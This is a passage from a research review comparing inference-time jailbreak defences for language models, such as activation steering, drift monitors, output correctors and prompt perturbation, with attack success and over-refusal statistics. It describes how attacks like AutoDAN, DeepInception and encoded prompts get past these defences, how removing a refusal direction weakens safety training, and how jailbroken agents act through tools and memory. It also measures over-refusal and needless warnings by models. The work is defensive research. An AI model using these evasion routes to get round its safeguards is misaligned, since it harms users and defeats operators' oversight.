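SafeNudge was less safe than self-reflection, but it was far faster and reduced performance on ordinary tasks less. It made the text only slightly less fluent. When WildGuard was the judge instead, it labelled more answers unsafe in every case, including 78.8% of those from the undefended model and 45.0% of those from SafeNudge.

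The remaining failures probably arose because the model often returned to the harmful task after the correction, much as it can after a SafeDecoding refusal. The classifier probably did not cause most of them, since it recognised 97% of unsafe responses in data it was not trained on, and unsafe answers usually became recognisable within 5 to 20 tokens. The correction also relies on the model's own safety training. On a version of Llama without that training, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%.

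### TrajGuard: watching for drift

TrajGuard monitors the model's internal states while the model writes. It works during decoding but is closer to a detection defence, because it stops a harmful answer instead of steering it. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreak prompts often produced internal states similar to those for harmless prompts. As the model began to write harmful content, the states drifted towards those typical of harmful requests. On average, the drift happened almost at once on Vicuna, but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama 2.

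To measure the drift, the researchers first recorded internal states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. They chose the eight layers of the model that best separated jailbreaks from harmless text. For each new token and layer, TrajGuard calculates

risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the harmful group

The distances account for how widely each group spreads in different directions. A single odd token can produce a high value, so the system averages the risk over eight tokens and all eight layers, then blends the result with earlier values. If the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. A judge, by default the protected model itself, reads the prompt and the partial answer. If it finds harm, the answer ends. Otherwise, the system resets the risk score to a safe starting value and the model continues.

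The main test used 12 attacks. GPT-4o graded the answers, and only those with the highest harm grade counted as successful attacks. The table compares TrajGuard with Qwen3Guard, a separate model that filters prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

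The two are fairly close on safety, and TrajGuard's larger advantage is that it adds less delay and fewer false positives. On Vicuna, it added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 for the filter. It raised the false positive rate on XSTest's harmless prompts by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the filter. The rate was already 37% without either defence.

Without the judge, the false positive rate rose by 18.4 points. The judge causes most of the delay, but it is rarely called on ordinary prompts, averaging 0.06 calls per prompt on general instructions. The average was 0.47 on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous.

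Some of the successful attacks probably triggered the monitor but misled the judge. When Liu and colleagues used a specially trained version of Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of Vicuna itself, DeepInception's attack success rate fell from 16% to 0%. But they had trained this judge on other examples of DeepInception, so the result may not extend to new kinds of attack.

TrajGuard also can't act until the model has written some harmful text. It usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but DeepInception took about 86 tokens on average, which is several sentences. If the chatbot displays each word as the model writes it, the user has already seen that text. An operator could hold back the first part of every answer, but everyone would then wait a little longer.

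### What a customer of a closed model can add

A customer who can only send prompts and receive finished answers cannot add any of these methods. The access required differs:

| Method | Access to the protected model |
|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities, control over the first tokens, and weights from which to train the expert |
| SecDecoding | Token probabilities and control over each token |
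| RAIN | Probabilities of possible continuations and the ability to return to an earlier point |
| SafeNudge | Internal states, or only the growing text if a separate model does the checking, plus the ability to insert text into an unfinished answer |
| TrajGuard | Internal states during generation |

SecDecoding comes closest to working from outside the model, because the customer can run both of its small models. Wang and colleagues report testing it on GPT-3.5, whose interface supplied probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and give ASRs of 0% or 1% for five attacks. But these figures, and the five for undefended GPT-3.5, are identical to the paper's figures for Qwen2-7B, which suggests a copying error. Five tokens may also be too few, because a strong jailbreak could push every refusal token out of the top five.

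Even with access to token probabilities, the customer would have to choose each token and have the model continue from an unfinished answer. SafeNudge with a separate checking model has the same requirement. An interface that lets customers write the start of an answer can also help attackers, who could start it with agreement to a harmful request, as in the SafeNudge experiment.

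## Steering internal activations and revising finished answers

TrajGuard only monitors a model's internal states, whereas activation steering changes them, usually to push the model towards refusal. A defence can also have a second model rewrite the finished answer.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, and each of the model's 32 layers updates the list. A single number rarely means much by itself, but similar prompts tend to produce similar lists.

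To build a steering vector, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

While the model runs, the defence adds this vector to the current activations h:

h′ = h + λ·v

The strength λ sets how far the activations move. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with averages of (4, 1, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 3) for harmless ones. Then v is (3, 0, −1). A jailbreak that produces (2, 5, 3) resembles the harmless group in its first and third numbers. Adding v with λ = 1 gives (5, 5, 2), which is closer to the harmful group in those two numbers. The second number stays the same because both groups have the same average there.

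*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a single direction in the activations of each chat model it examined that controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it from all layers made them far less likely to refuse harmful ones. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore weaken its safety training by removing this direction.

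The meaning of the direction depends on which prompts the researchers compare. Researchers commonly compare prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. On Llama 3, steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time, and steering them along the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. But the two directions are not interchangeable, because they had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart.

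### Steering only some prompts

Those refusals of harmless instructions happen because the formula adds the same vector, at the same strength, to every prompt. In the three-number example, it moves a harmless prompt at (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 2), close to the harmful average. Lowering λ reduces these refusals but may leave jailbreaks working, and raising it too far can make the text incoherent.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give an example from a small Qwen model. With a refusal vector added to every prompt, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, adds a switch:

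h′ = h + f·α·v

α is the strength, and f is either 1 or 0. CAST sets f by comparing the activations with a second vector, the condition vector, which represents a type of prompt. If the similarity passes a threshold, f is 1 and steering begins. With CAST, the Qwen model answered the euro question, although it listed the European Union as a country.

Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for harm from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones. An operator can also combine narrower conditions, for example to refuse adult content or anything other than legal questions. CAST leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs access to the activations.

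The switch helps only if it detects the jailbreak. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CAST against seven jailbreak methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST stopped every attack that used AutoDAN or AIM, a handwritten persona prompt, but none of those written in cipher. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average ASR was 58.0% with CAST and 58.6% with no defence. A condition vector made from plainly worded requests may not match a disguised request. The attack prompts were fixed, so the test does not show how well CAST would work against an attacker who knew about the switch.

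### JBShield: two concepts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extracts two directions from a model's activations. The "toxic concept" comes from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak concept" from the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. In the paper's account, a jailbreak prompt still activates the toxic concept, but the jailbreak concept outweighs it.

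To check this, they looked for the vocabulary words closest to each direction. In Mistral 7B, the toxic concept for plain harmful prompts matched "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak concept matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, and "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN. Other matches were much less clear, such as "CHANT" and "plaat" for GCG, so the explanation fits some attacks better than others.

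The defence works as follows:

1. Choose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, and the layer where jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts differ most.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the new prompt's activations, and measure how closely the result lines up with the toxic concept. Do the same with the harmful average and the jailbreak concept.
3. If both similarities pass their thresholds, treat the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise, leave the model alone.
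4. For a jailbreak, strengthen the toxic concept at one layer and weaken the jailbreak concept at the other:

   h′ = h + δ_toxic × v_toxic

   h′ = h − δ_jailbreak × v_jailbreak

The steering strengths come from the data. For example, δ_toxic is the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the toxic direction, so the adjustment is about as large as the difference it is meant to restore.

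Zhang and colleagues calibrated the defence with 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of the type under test. They used nine attacks, with 50 prompts each. The table gives the average ASR. Its last column comes from a separate test of 850 AutoDAN prompts in which they had replaced the harmful request with a harmless one.

| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: JBShield | Harmless AutoDAN prompts wrongly flagged |
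|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% | 81% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0% | 7% |

Across the five models, average ASR fell from 61% to 2.6%, which the paper reports as 2%. Both adjustments contributed, since average ASR was 12% without the toxic adjustment and 13% without the jailbreak adjustment.

Zhang and colleagues say performance "slightly declined" on two models, but the last column shows that the detector wrongly flagged four in five of these harmless prompts there. The detector could also wrongly flag ordinary role-play. The paper's main measure of utility, accuracy on MMLU, fell by less than 2%, but it would not reveal this problem because MMLU questions do not resemble jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues later found a large increase in over-refusal on XSTest.

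Calibrating JBShield on the attack under test also gives it an advantage that an operator may not have. When the researchers calibrated on one attack and tested on another, detection accuracy on Mistral usually stayed above 84%. But detection worked poorly for Puzzler, an attack that gives indirect clues to a harmful request, and the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell below 0.2 out of 1.

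JBShield needs access to the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about it by changing three attack methods so that each search also tried to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. In the text, they report an average attack success rate of 0.4% for the version based on AutoDAN, but their figures for the five models average 3.6%, with 18% on Vicuna 7B. The version based on GCG succeeded 14% of the time on Mistral, compared with 36% for ordinary GCG in the main test. Knowing about a defence should not make an attacker worse at beating it, so the modified search was probably not strong.

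### TERM: reversing part of the model's own computation

TERM has no steering vector. It changes how strongly one layer updates the activations, using a signal from attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to earlier tokens. If p₁…p_K are the weights on K earlier tokens, their normalised entropy is

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Four equal weights give H = 1. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12, because nearly all the attention falls on one token.

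TERM first measures the average entropy near the end of the prompt. As the model writes, TERM compares recent entropy with this baseline and converts any increase into a value η between 0 and 1. It then blends the new value with earlier ones and calculates a multiplier ω. With the main settings for Llama 3.1,

Cₜ = 0.5 × Cₜ₋₁ + 0.5 × ηₜ

ωₜ = 1 − 9Cₜ, but never below −1

A layer normally takes activations h and adds an update r. TERM changes this to

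h′ = h + ωₜ × r

When C is close to 0, the update is almost unchanged. The update disappears when C reaches 1/9 and is fully reversed at 2/9 or more. If C starts at zero, a single step with η above about 0.44 fully reverses the update, so in practice the method can behave much like a switch.

Reversing the update seems to be essential to TERM. When Dang and colleagues allowed TERM only to weaken the update, the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 was 58%, close to the 62% without a defence. Removing the baseline raised the over-refusal rate from 1.4% with the full method to 78%, and removing the blending raised it to 83%.

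The main test used seven attacks: AIM, AutoDAN, GCG, cipher, multilingual prompts, ReNeLLM (which nests a request inside other scenarios) and Jailbroken (a collection of several techniques). GPT-4o judged the answers. The over-refusal figures average the rates on XSTest and OKTest, whose 300 prompts are harmless but contain words that may trigger a refusal. The paper reports the share of attacks stopped, which is converted to ASR in the table.

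| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | Qwen2.5 7B: over-refusal | Gemma 2 9B: ASR | Gemma 2 9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 5.0% | 69.7% | 13.7% |
| ROSE | 20.1% | 9.5% | 55.0% | 3.0% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Self-CD | 45.0% | 6.3% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 68.4% | 14.8% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4% | 8.6% | 30.4% | 6.8% | 58.4% | 16.7% |
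| Surgical | 24.3% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 4.8% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| InferAligner | 28.1% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 6.6% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| CAST | 36.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 4.4% | 65.9% | 18.1% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| TERM | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 6.8% |

ROSE and Self-CD adjust token probabilities, and the other five baselines steer activations. TERM has the lowest average ASR and over-refusal on all three models. Among the baselines, only AdaSteer, which sets its steering strength for each prompt, comes close. Self-CD and Surgical were designed to reduce false refusals, so their high ASRs are not very informative. Yet Surgical tripled over-refusal on Llama 3.1, perhaps because its settings did not suit that model.

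In a separate comparison on six of the attacks, AlphaSteer had a lower ASR than TERM on Gemma 2 (0.7% against 10.8%), but it refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts (20.8% against 5.2%).

TERM had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 2.7 percentage points on Llama 3.1 and 3.8 on Qwen2.5, while MMLU scores changed by less than one point. With TERM, Llama 3.1 generated text at 94% of its normal speed.

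Results on other models were less consistent. TERM cut ASR from 55% to 13% on Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 33% to 32% on Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 14B, 15.9% of all attack prompts worked only without TERM, and 8.6% worked only with it. TERM also made the model refuse 6.0% of harmless prompts that it had otherwise answered, and answer 1.6% that it had otherwise refused.

It is unclear why reversing an update should make a model safer. Attention entropy separated harmful requests from maths problems almost perfectly at some layers, but it often did little better than chance at separating them from ordinary harmless instructions. In a test with no intervention, Dang and colleagues used a slightly different version of C to detect jailbreaks, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts. It caught almost no jailbreaks. When they used training data to choose whether to flag high or low values,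 it caught 65% by the fourth step. TERM may therefore intervene on many harmless prompts too. If so, its low over-refusal depends on how the reversal affects them. On Llama 3.1, the reversal moved the average activations towards refusal for GCG prompts and away from refusal for XSTest prompts, but Dang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Dang and colleagues also print sample answers in which undefended models give irrelevant warnings, a milder form of overcaution that an over-refusal rate can miss. One model treated a slang word for engine sludge as a racial slur before giving useful advice. Another answer added a warning about violence and horror to a question about a story. With TERM, the replies explained the slang and asked for the story's title.

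In two further examples, Gemma 3 4B refused harmless questions when undefended but answered them when defended with TERM. One of the questions was about how to cut jobs at a company. These examples are not typical of the model, whose over-refusal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.7% with TERM.

The defence needs access to attention weights and control over a layer's update. Dang and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it and left this to future work.

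### Token Highlighter: weakening influential words

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) intervenes earlier, at the embeddings that represent the prompt before the first layer. RESTA adds random noise to these embeddings, whereas Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that do most to make the model begin with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."

It first calculates the affirmation loss:

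loss = −log p("Sure, I'd like to help you with this." | prompt)

A low loss means the model is likely to agree. The gradient of this loss shows how much a small change to each token's embedding would affect the loss. Token Highlighter picks the quarter of tokens with the largest gradients and multiplies their embeddings by β, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used β = 0.3 for Vicuna 7B and 0.5 for Llama 2 7B. The model then answers the altered prompt.

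In a GCG prompt, the highlighted tokens were all in the suffix. In prompts from TAP, which uses another model to rewrite requests, they included role-play instructions and demands that the answer begin agreeably. The method also weakens a quarter of the tokens in every harmless prompt. These were mostly punctuation or words such as "How" and "Please", which a question can often do without. But in the earlier spelling request, the method might weaken part of the quoted sentence.

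Across six attacks on Vicuna, the average attack success rate fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best competing method that kept answer quality high. Llama 2 was a less useful test because every defence brought its attack success rate close to zero. The defence adds one forward and one backward pass through the model.

When Hu and colleagues combined the method with a self-reminder on Vicuna, lowering β reduced ASR but also made answers to ordinary questions worse, as measured by their win rate against an older model's answers. The reminder alone had an ASR of 42.7% and a win rate of 68.4%. These fell to 36.2% and 65.3% at β = 0.5, and to 2.3% and 53.6% at β = 0.3. Lowering β further to 0.2 reduced ASR only slightly, to 1.5%, but cut the win rate to 32.8%.

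Token Highlighter needs access to gradients and embeddings. Hu and colleagues tested it against versions of GCG and TAP adapted to the defence. The adapted GCG raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2. The adapted TAP raised it by about 4 points on Vicuna and 1 on Llama 2. These increases are modest, but they come from only two attack methods.

### Aligner: a second model that corrects the answer

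Revising a finished answer requires only its text, so a customer of a closed model can do it too. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind SemanticSmooth, trained a separate model called Aligner to do this. It reads the user's question and the first model's answer, then copies the answer if it is good or writes a corrected version if it is not.

The training data consists of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a correction y_c. GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators wrote the corrections. Training minimises

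−log p(y_c | y₀, x)

so that the correction becomes a likely response to the question and the original answer. The researchers first trained Aligner to copy answers unchanged, which improved the final results. They made versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and each can work with many different models without retraining.

Across 11 models, the 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average. The abstract also reports a 68.9% gain in helpfulness, but that figure comes from tests of empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries. On the two sets of safety questions, helpfulness improved by 21.9%.

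Aligner can remove harmful details, add missing information or replace an unnecessary refusal with a useful answer. It can also make good answers worse. On one of the safety sets, it reduced the helpfulness of Llama 2 70B's answers by 6.6% and those of Llama 2 7B by 5.7%. It also reduced GPT-4's reliability on TruthfulQA by 1.2%. A small model may lack the information needed to correct a larger one, and it could misclassify safety advice as harmful. For instance, it might remove the chemical names from a warning about which cleaning products not to mix.

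A model trained to repair refusals might also turn a justified refusal into harmful help. In Mia and colleagues' tests, adding Aligner made Llama 3.1 more likely to help with directly worded harmful requests, although it reduced the success of jailbreaks. Aligner reads the user's prompt, so a jailbreak could influence it too. Ji and colleagues' main tests used ordinary questions and did not include an attacker who knew about Aligner.

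Aligner must wait for the complete answer, so the user cannot read the answer as the first model writes it. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, and the first model continues from the corrected text. This may prevent a mistake from affecting the rest of the answer, but it requires an interface that can continue an unfinished answer, which the original Aligner does not need.

Checks on the answer, including both of these versions, can't undo what an agent has already done. Suppose the support chatbot from the earlier example can send email, and a jailbreak makes it email customers to ask for their passwords. Aligner could turn the chatbot's closing report into a polite refusal, but the customers would already have the email. An agent can also save harmful instructions to its memory and retrieve them in a later conversation.

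Mia and colleagues found an even wider gap between an agent's plans and its final answers with another defence, self-evaluation. It reduced the ASR of final answers to 0% for three attacks, but 94% of the agent's plans were unsafe under an attack on planning, and 96% of its memory entries were unsafe under an attack on memory. To prevent the harm, a defence would have to check each plan, memory entry and tool call before the agent acts on it.

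## How the form of the input changes the result

An average attack success rate (ASR) can hide large differences between attacks. The broadest recent evidence comes from Mia and colleagues, who tested 16 defences in an agent with fixed tools, retrieval and memory. They changed only the defence and the model that writes the final answer, either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Nine attacks on one model

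The jailbreak test applied nine attacks to the first 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, with manual checks. An answer counted as a success if it gave instructions, code or other specific help that somebody could act on. The attack-by-attack results cover only Llama. The table gives ASRs for the 11 defences discussed in earlier sections, ordering the attacks by how well they worked on the undefended model.

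| Defence | AutoDAN | CodeChameleon | DeepInception | TAP | Cipher | PAIR | Jailbroken | ICA | GCG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 62% | 42% | 40% | 40% | 22% | 22% | 2% | 0% | 34.0% |
| ICD | 66% | 46% | 16% | 24% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 48% | 60% | 6% | 26% | 6% | 20% | 12% | 0% | 2% | 20.0% |
| Self-evaluation | 44% | 22% | 26% | 38% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |
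| SafeDecoding | 28% | 40% | 44% | 24% | 0% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 17.6% |
| RPO | 64% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Self-reminder | 20% | 18% | 8% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Goal prioritisation | 10% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Aligner | 2% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Intention analysis | 0% | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
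| JBShield | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

CodeChameleon encodes a request and relies on the model's ability to read code to recover it. ICA supplies examples in which an assistant complies.

Which defence works better can depend on the attack. AutoDAN prompts succeeded 28% of the time against SafeDecoding and 48% against SmoothLLM, but DeepInception prompts succeeded 44% of the time against SafeDecoding and only 6% against SmoothLLM. RPO stopped every CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompt, but 64% of AutoDAN prompts still worked. Tests using only one or two of these attacks could have led to a recommendation for almost any of these defences.

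The GCG column cannot show whether a defence works, because the undefended model already resisted all 50 prompts. ICD's 0% is therefore no improvement, and SmoothLLM's 2% is one answer out of 50. The column also cannot confirm SmoothLLM's strongest published results, which are against GCG. The ICA column has the same problem. Without these two attacks, the undefended average is 43% and SmoothLLM's is 25%.

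SmoothLLM's result for CodeChameleon is surprising, because changing characters in encoded text might be expected to make the text unusable. The model may have recovered the request despite the errors. Paraphrasing stopped all 50 of these prompts, perhaps because it replaced the code with a description of the code. Mia and colleagues do not test either explanation.

Paraphrasing let through only three of the 450 attacks. Some of this success may come from general caution, because the model also refused a third of XSTest's harmless prompts when they were paraphrased.

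With 50 prompts per attack, small differences mean little. A measured rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. For rates near zero, *Breaking the Assumptions* uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable there:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. If one succeeds, it runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. A difference between 0% and 2% in the table could therefore be chance, but the gap between SmoothLLM's rates of 6% for DeepInception and 60% for CodeChameleon is far too large to be.

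One response to these differences is to choose a defence for each prompt. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to sort prompts into harmless ones, suffix attacks and attacks that work through meaning. The system corrects or erases text in suffix attacks, and summarises or rewrites attacks that work through meaning. Harmless prompts go straight to the chatbot, because changing them could make the answers worse. The sorting model is the weak point, since a jailbreak that it labels harmless skips the prompt defences. If it could identify malicious prompts reliably, the system could refuse them instead of altering them.

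### The same defences on Vicuna in 2024

Xu and colleagues had already found uneven results when they introduced SafeDecoding and also tested six existing defences on Vicuna 7B. The table gives the ASR from a keyword judge, with GPT-4's average harm score, on a scale of 1 to 5, in brackets.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (4.70) | 88% (4.92) | 88% (4.66) | 100% (3.62) | 83% (4.18) | 40% (3.63) |
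| Perplexity filter | 0% (1.02) | 88% (4.92) | 88% (4.66) | 100% (3.62) | 83% (4.18) | 40% (3.63) |
| Paraphrasing | 20% (1.80) | 70% (3.32) | 26% (2.02) | 100% (3.60) | 58% (3.15) | 32% (2.31) |
| Retokenization | 42% (1.58) | 76% (2.62) | 76% (3.76) | 100% (3.16) | 72% (3.80) | 53% (2.58) |
| Self-reminder | 42% (2.76) | 70% (4.64) | 48% (2.72) | 100% (3.66) | 45% (2.75) | 35% (3.55) |
| ICD | 70% (3.86) | 80% (4.50) | 54% (3.22) | 100% (3.96) | 47% (2.80) | 38% (3.56) |
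| Self-examination | 12% (1.40) | 4% (1.14) | 12% (1.60) | 88% (3.00) | 16% (1.44) | 12% (1.44) |

The perplexity filter stopped every GCG suffix but had no effect on the other five attacks, whose prompts are readable. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 20%, but DeepInception's stayed at 100% and its harm score barely changed. DeepInception may survive rewording because a paraphrase can keep its story within a story.

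The form of the attack does not determine the result by itself. In 2024, SafeDecoding was the only defence that stopped DeepInception on Vicuna. In Mia and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding was the only defence in the table that did not reduce DeepInception's attack success rate, while paraphrasing reduced it to 0%. The two teams used different models, judges and implementations, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the reversal. An operator cannot safely assume that a defence that stops a type of attack on one model will stop it on another.

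### Fluent prompts on larger models

The audit in *Breaking the Assumptions* used only meaning-level attacks. It ran 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. With no defence in place, four of the models refused every prompt. Phi-4 answered 24% and Granite 4.1 answered 56%, according to Llama Guard.

SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters changed, did not lower the average attack success rate (ASR), which was 13.3% without it and 15.2% with it. Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.32), and Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%. The audit attributes this rise to the defence and counts 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence as worse than no defence.

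The 14-point rise in Phi-4's attack success rate (ASR) under SmoothLLM is weak evidence that the defence made the model less safe. The audit also tested a perplexity filter, which flagged none of 3,000 records, so the models should have received the same prompts as they did without a defence. Yet Phi-4's ASR was 11% in those runs and 24% in the undefended ones, a 13-point difference without any real intervention. The finding that SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection is more secure, because it doesn't depend on one model.

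Another defence in the audit hides 30% of the words and asks the model to fill the gaps before a vote. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. The fall on Granite is statistically significant by the audit's own test, so some alterations of fluent prompts work on some models.

### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

A defence also has to handle harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. *DoubtProbe* (2026) calls these a stress test because they show whether a defence can recognise harm without relying on familiar attack templates. Mia and colleagues ran this test with XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, again using GPT-5-mini as the judge.

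| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67% | 2.51% |
| SmoothLLM | 11.46% | 8.00% |
| Paraphrasing | 10.44% | 6.50% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.19% | 4.50% |
| Aligner | 4.08% | 23.81% |
| RPO | 4.00% | 6.50% |
| Goal prioritisation | 2.69% | 0.00% |
| Intention analysis | 2.59% | 0.50% |
| Self-evaluation | 1.56% | 3.52% |
| JBShield | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| Self-reminder | 1.01% | 2.01% |
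| ICD | 0.53% | 2.01% |

SmoothLLM and paraphrasing roughly tripled the attack success rate on Qwen and also raised it on Llama. With about 200 prompts, the 95% intervals for Qwen are roughly 2% to 7% without a defence and 8% to 17% with SmoothLLM, so that increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase on Llama with paraphrasing is less certain.

Of the 11 defences in the jailbreak table, paraphrasing was the most effective on Llama, but it made the model more likely to give harmful help in response to plain requests. Llama gave harmful help on 6.5% of the paraphrased plain requests, compared with 0.7% of the paraphrased jailbreaks. The two rates are not directly comparable because the requests came from different collections, but a low ASR on jailbreaks still does not guarantee a low ASR on plain requests.

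Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Vicuna in 2024. On direct requests from AdvBench, the keyword ASR was 8% with no defence, 14% with paraphrasing and 30% with retokenization. Self-reminders and ICD each reduced it to 0%.

These increases could come from the loss of cues that trigger refusal, or from judges that count confused but harmless answers as successful attacks.

The pattern across defences favours the hidden-cue explanation. In both studies, the defences that change the user's words raised the ASR, while self-reminders and ICD, which leave those words intact, lowered it. SmoothLLM's rise is stronger evidence because of its vote. Under the usual rule, the system returns a non-refusal only if most of the damaged copies avoid a refusal, so a few unlucky changes in one copy should not be enough. RPO fits less well, since it adds text without changing the request and still raised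 Llama's ASR.

Miscounting probably explains much of the increase in keyword ASR with retokenization on Vicuna. The average harm score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1.34 to 1.58 with either retokenization or paraphrasing, although keyword ASR rose by 22 points with retokenization and only 6 with paraphrasing. If all the extra "successes" with retokenization had been extremely harmful answers that replaced harmless ones, the average score would have risen by 0.88, not 0.24. On Llama 2, retokenization raised DeepInception's keyword ASR from 10% to 40% while the harm score fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16, so the 30-point rise was almost certainly an error in the keyword judging.

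Mia and colleagues' judge checked for usable help instead of refusal phrases, so it should be less prone to this mistake. But language-model judges also make errors. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. One contains 330 answers without explicit refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on these answers, but its precision was only 64.7%. These figures imply that it marked 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly. The best judge, JADES, breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with about 12% for the JailbreakBench judge.

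Suppose GPT-5-mini also wrongly marked 12% of harmless non-refusals as harmful. For such errors alone to produce SmoothLLM's 7.8-point rise on Qwen, the defence would have had to change the responses to about two-thirds of all the harmful prompts from refusals to harmless non-refusals. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured this judge's error rate on damaged prompts.

Rewording can also make a harmful request harmless. XSTest pairs many of its harmful prompts with harmless ones that differ by only a word or two, so a paraphraser might turn a prompt of the first kind into one of the second. The model would then be right to answer, but a judge that compared the answer with the original request might assess it wrongly.

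One other result is a reason for caution about the whole test. PARDEN asks a model to repeat its own answer and treats a failure to do so as a warning sign. A filter like this can remove harmful answers but shouldn't add any, yet Qwen's ASR rose from 3.67% to 44.33% with PARDEN in place. The most likely cause is a fault in how the defence was set up or scored. The SmoothLLM and paraphrasing results may still be right, but they would be more convincing if another team reproduced them.

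Hidden cues probably explain part of the increase on plain requests, and older work overstated the increase by using keyword judges. A direct test would be to put the original warning words back into the altered prompts and check whether the refusals return.

### Harmless prompts where exact wording matters

The form of a harmless prompt matters too. Most altered questions about cooking or travel will still get a useful answer, but some tasks have almost no room for change:

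- Arithmetic: if a SmoothLLM copy changes 2,480 to 2,780, the model can calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer. In a 200-character prompt with 12 digits, changing 5% of the characters at random alters at least one digit about 47% of the time. The vote does not help, because it compares refusals and not sums.
- Code: one changed character can introduce an error that was not in the user's program, and a paraphraser may describe the program instead of copying it.
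- Quotations: a paraphraser that replaces "may" with "must" in a contract clause changes what the clause requires.
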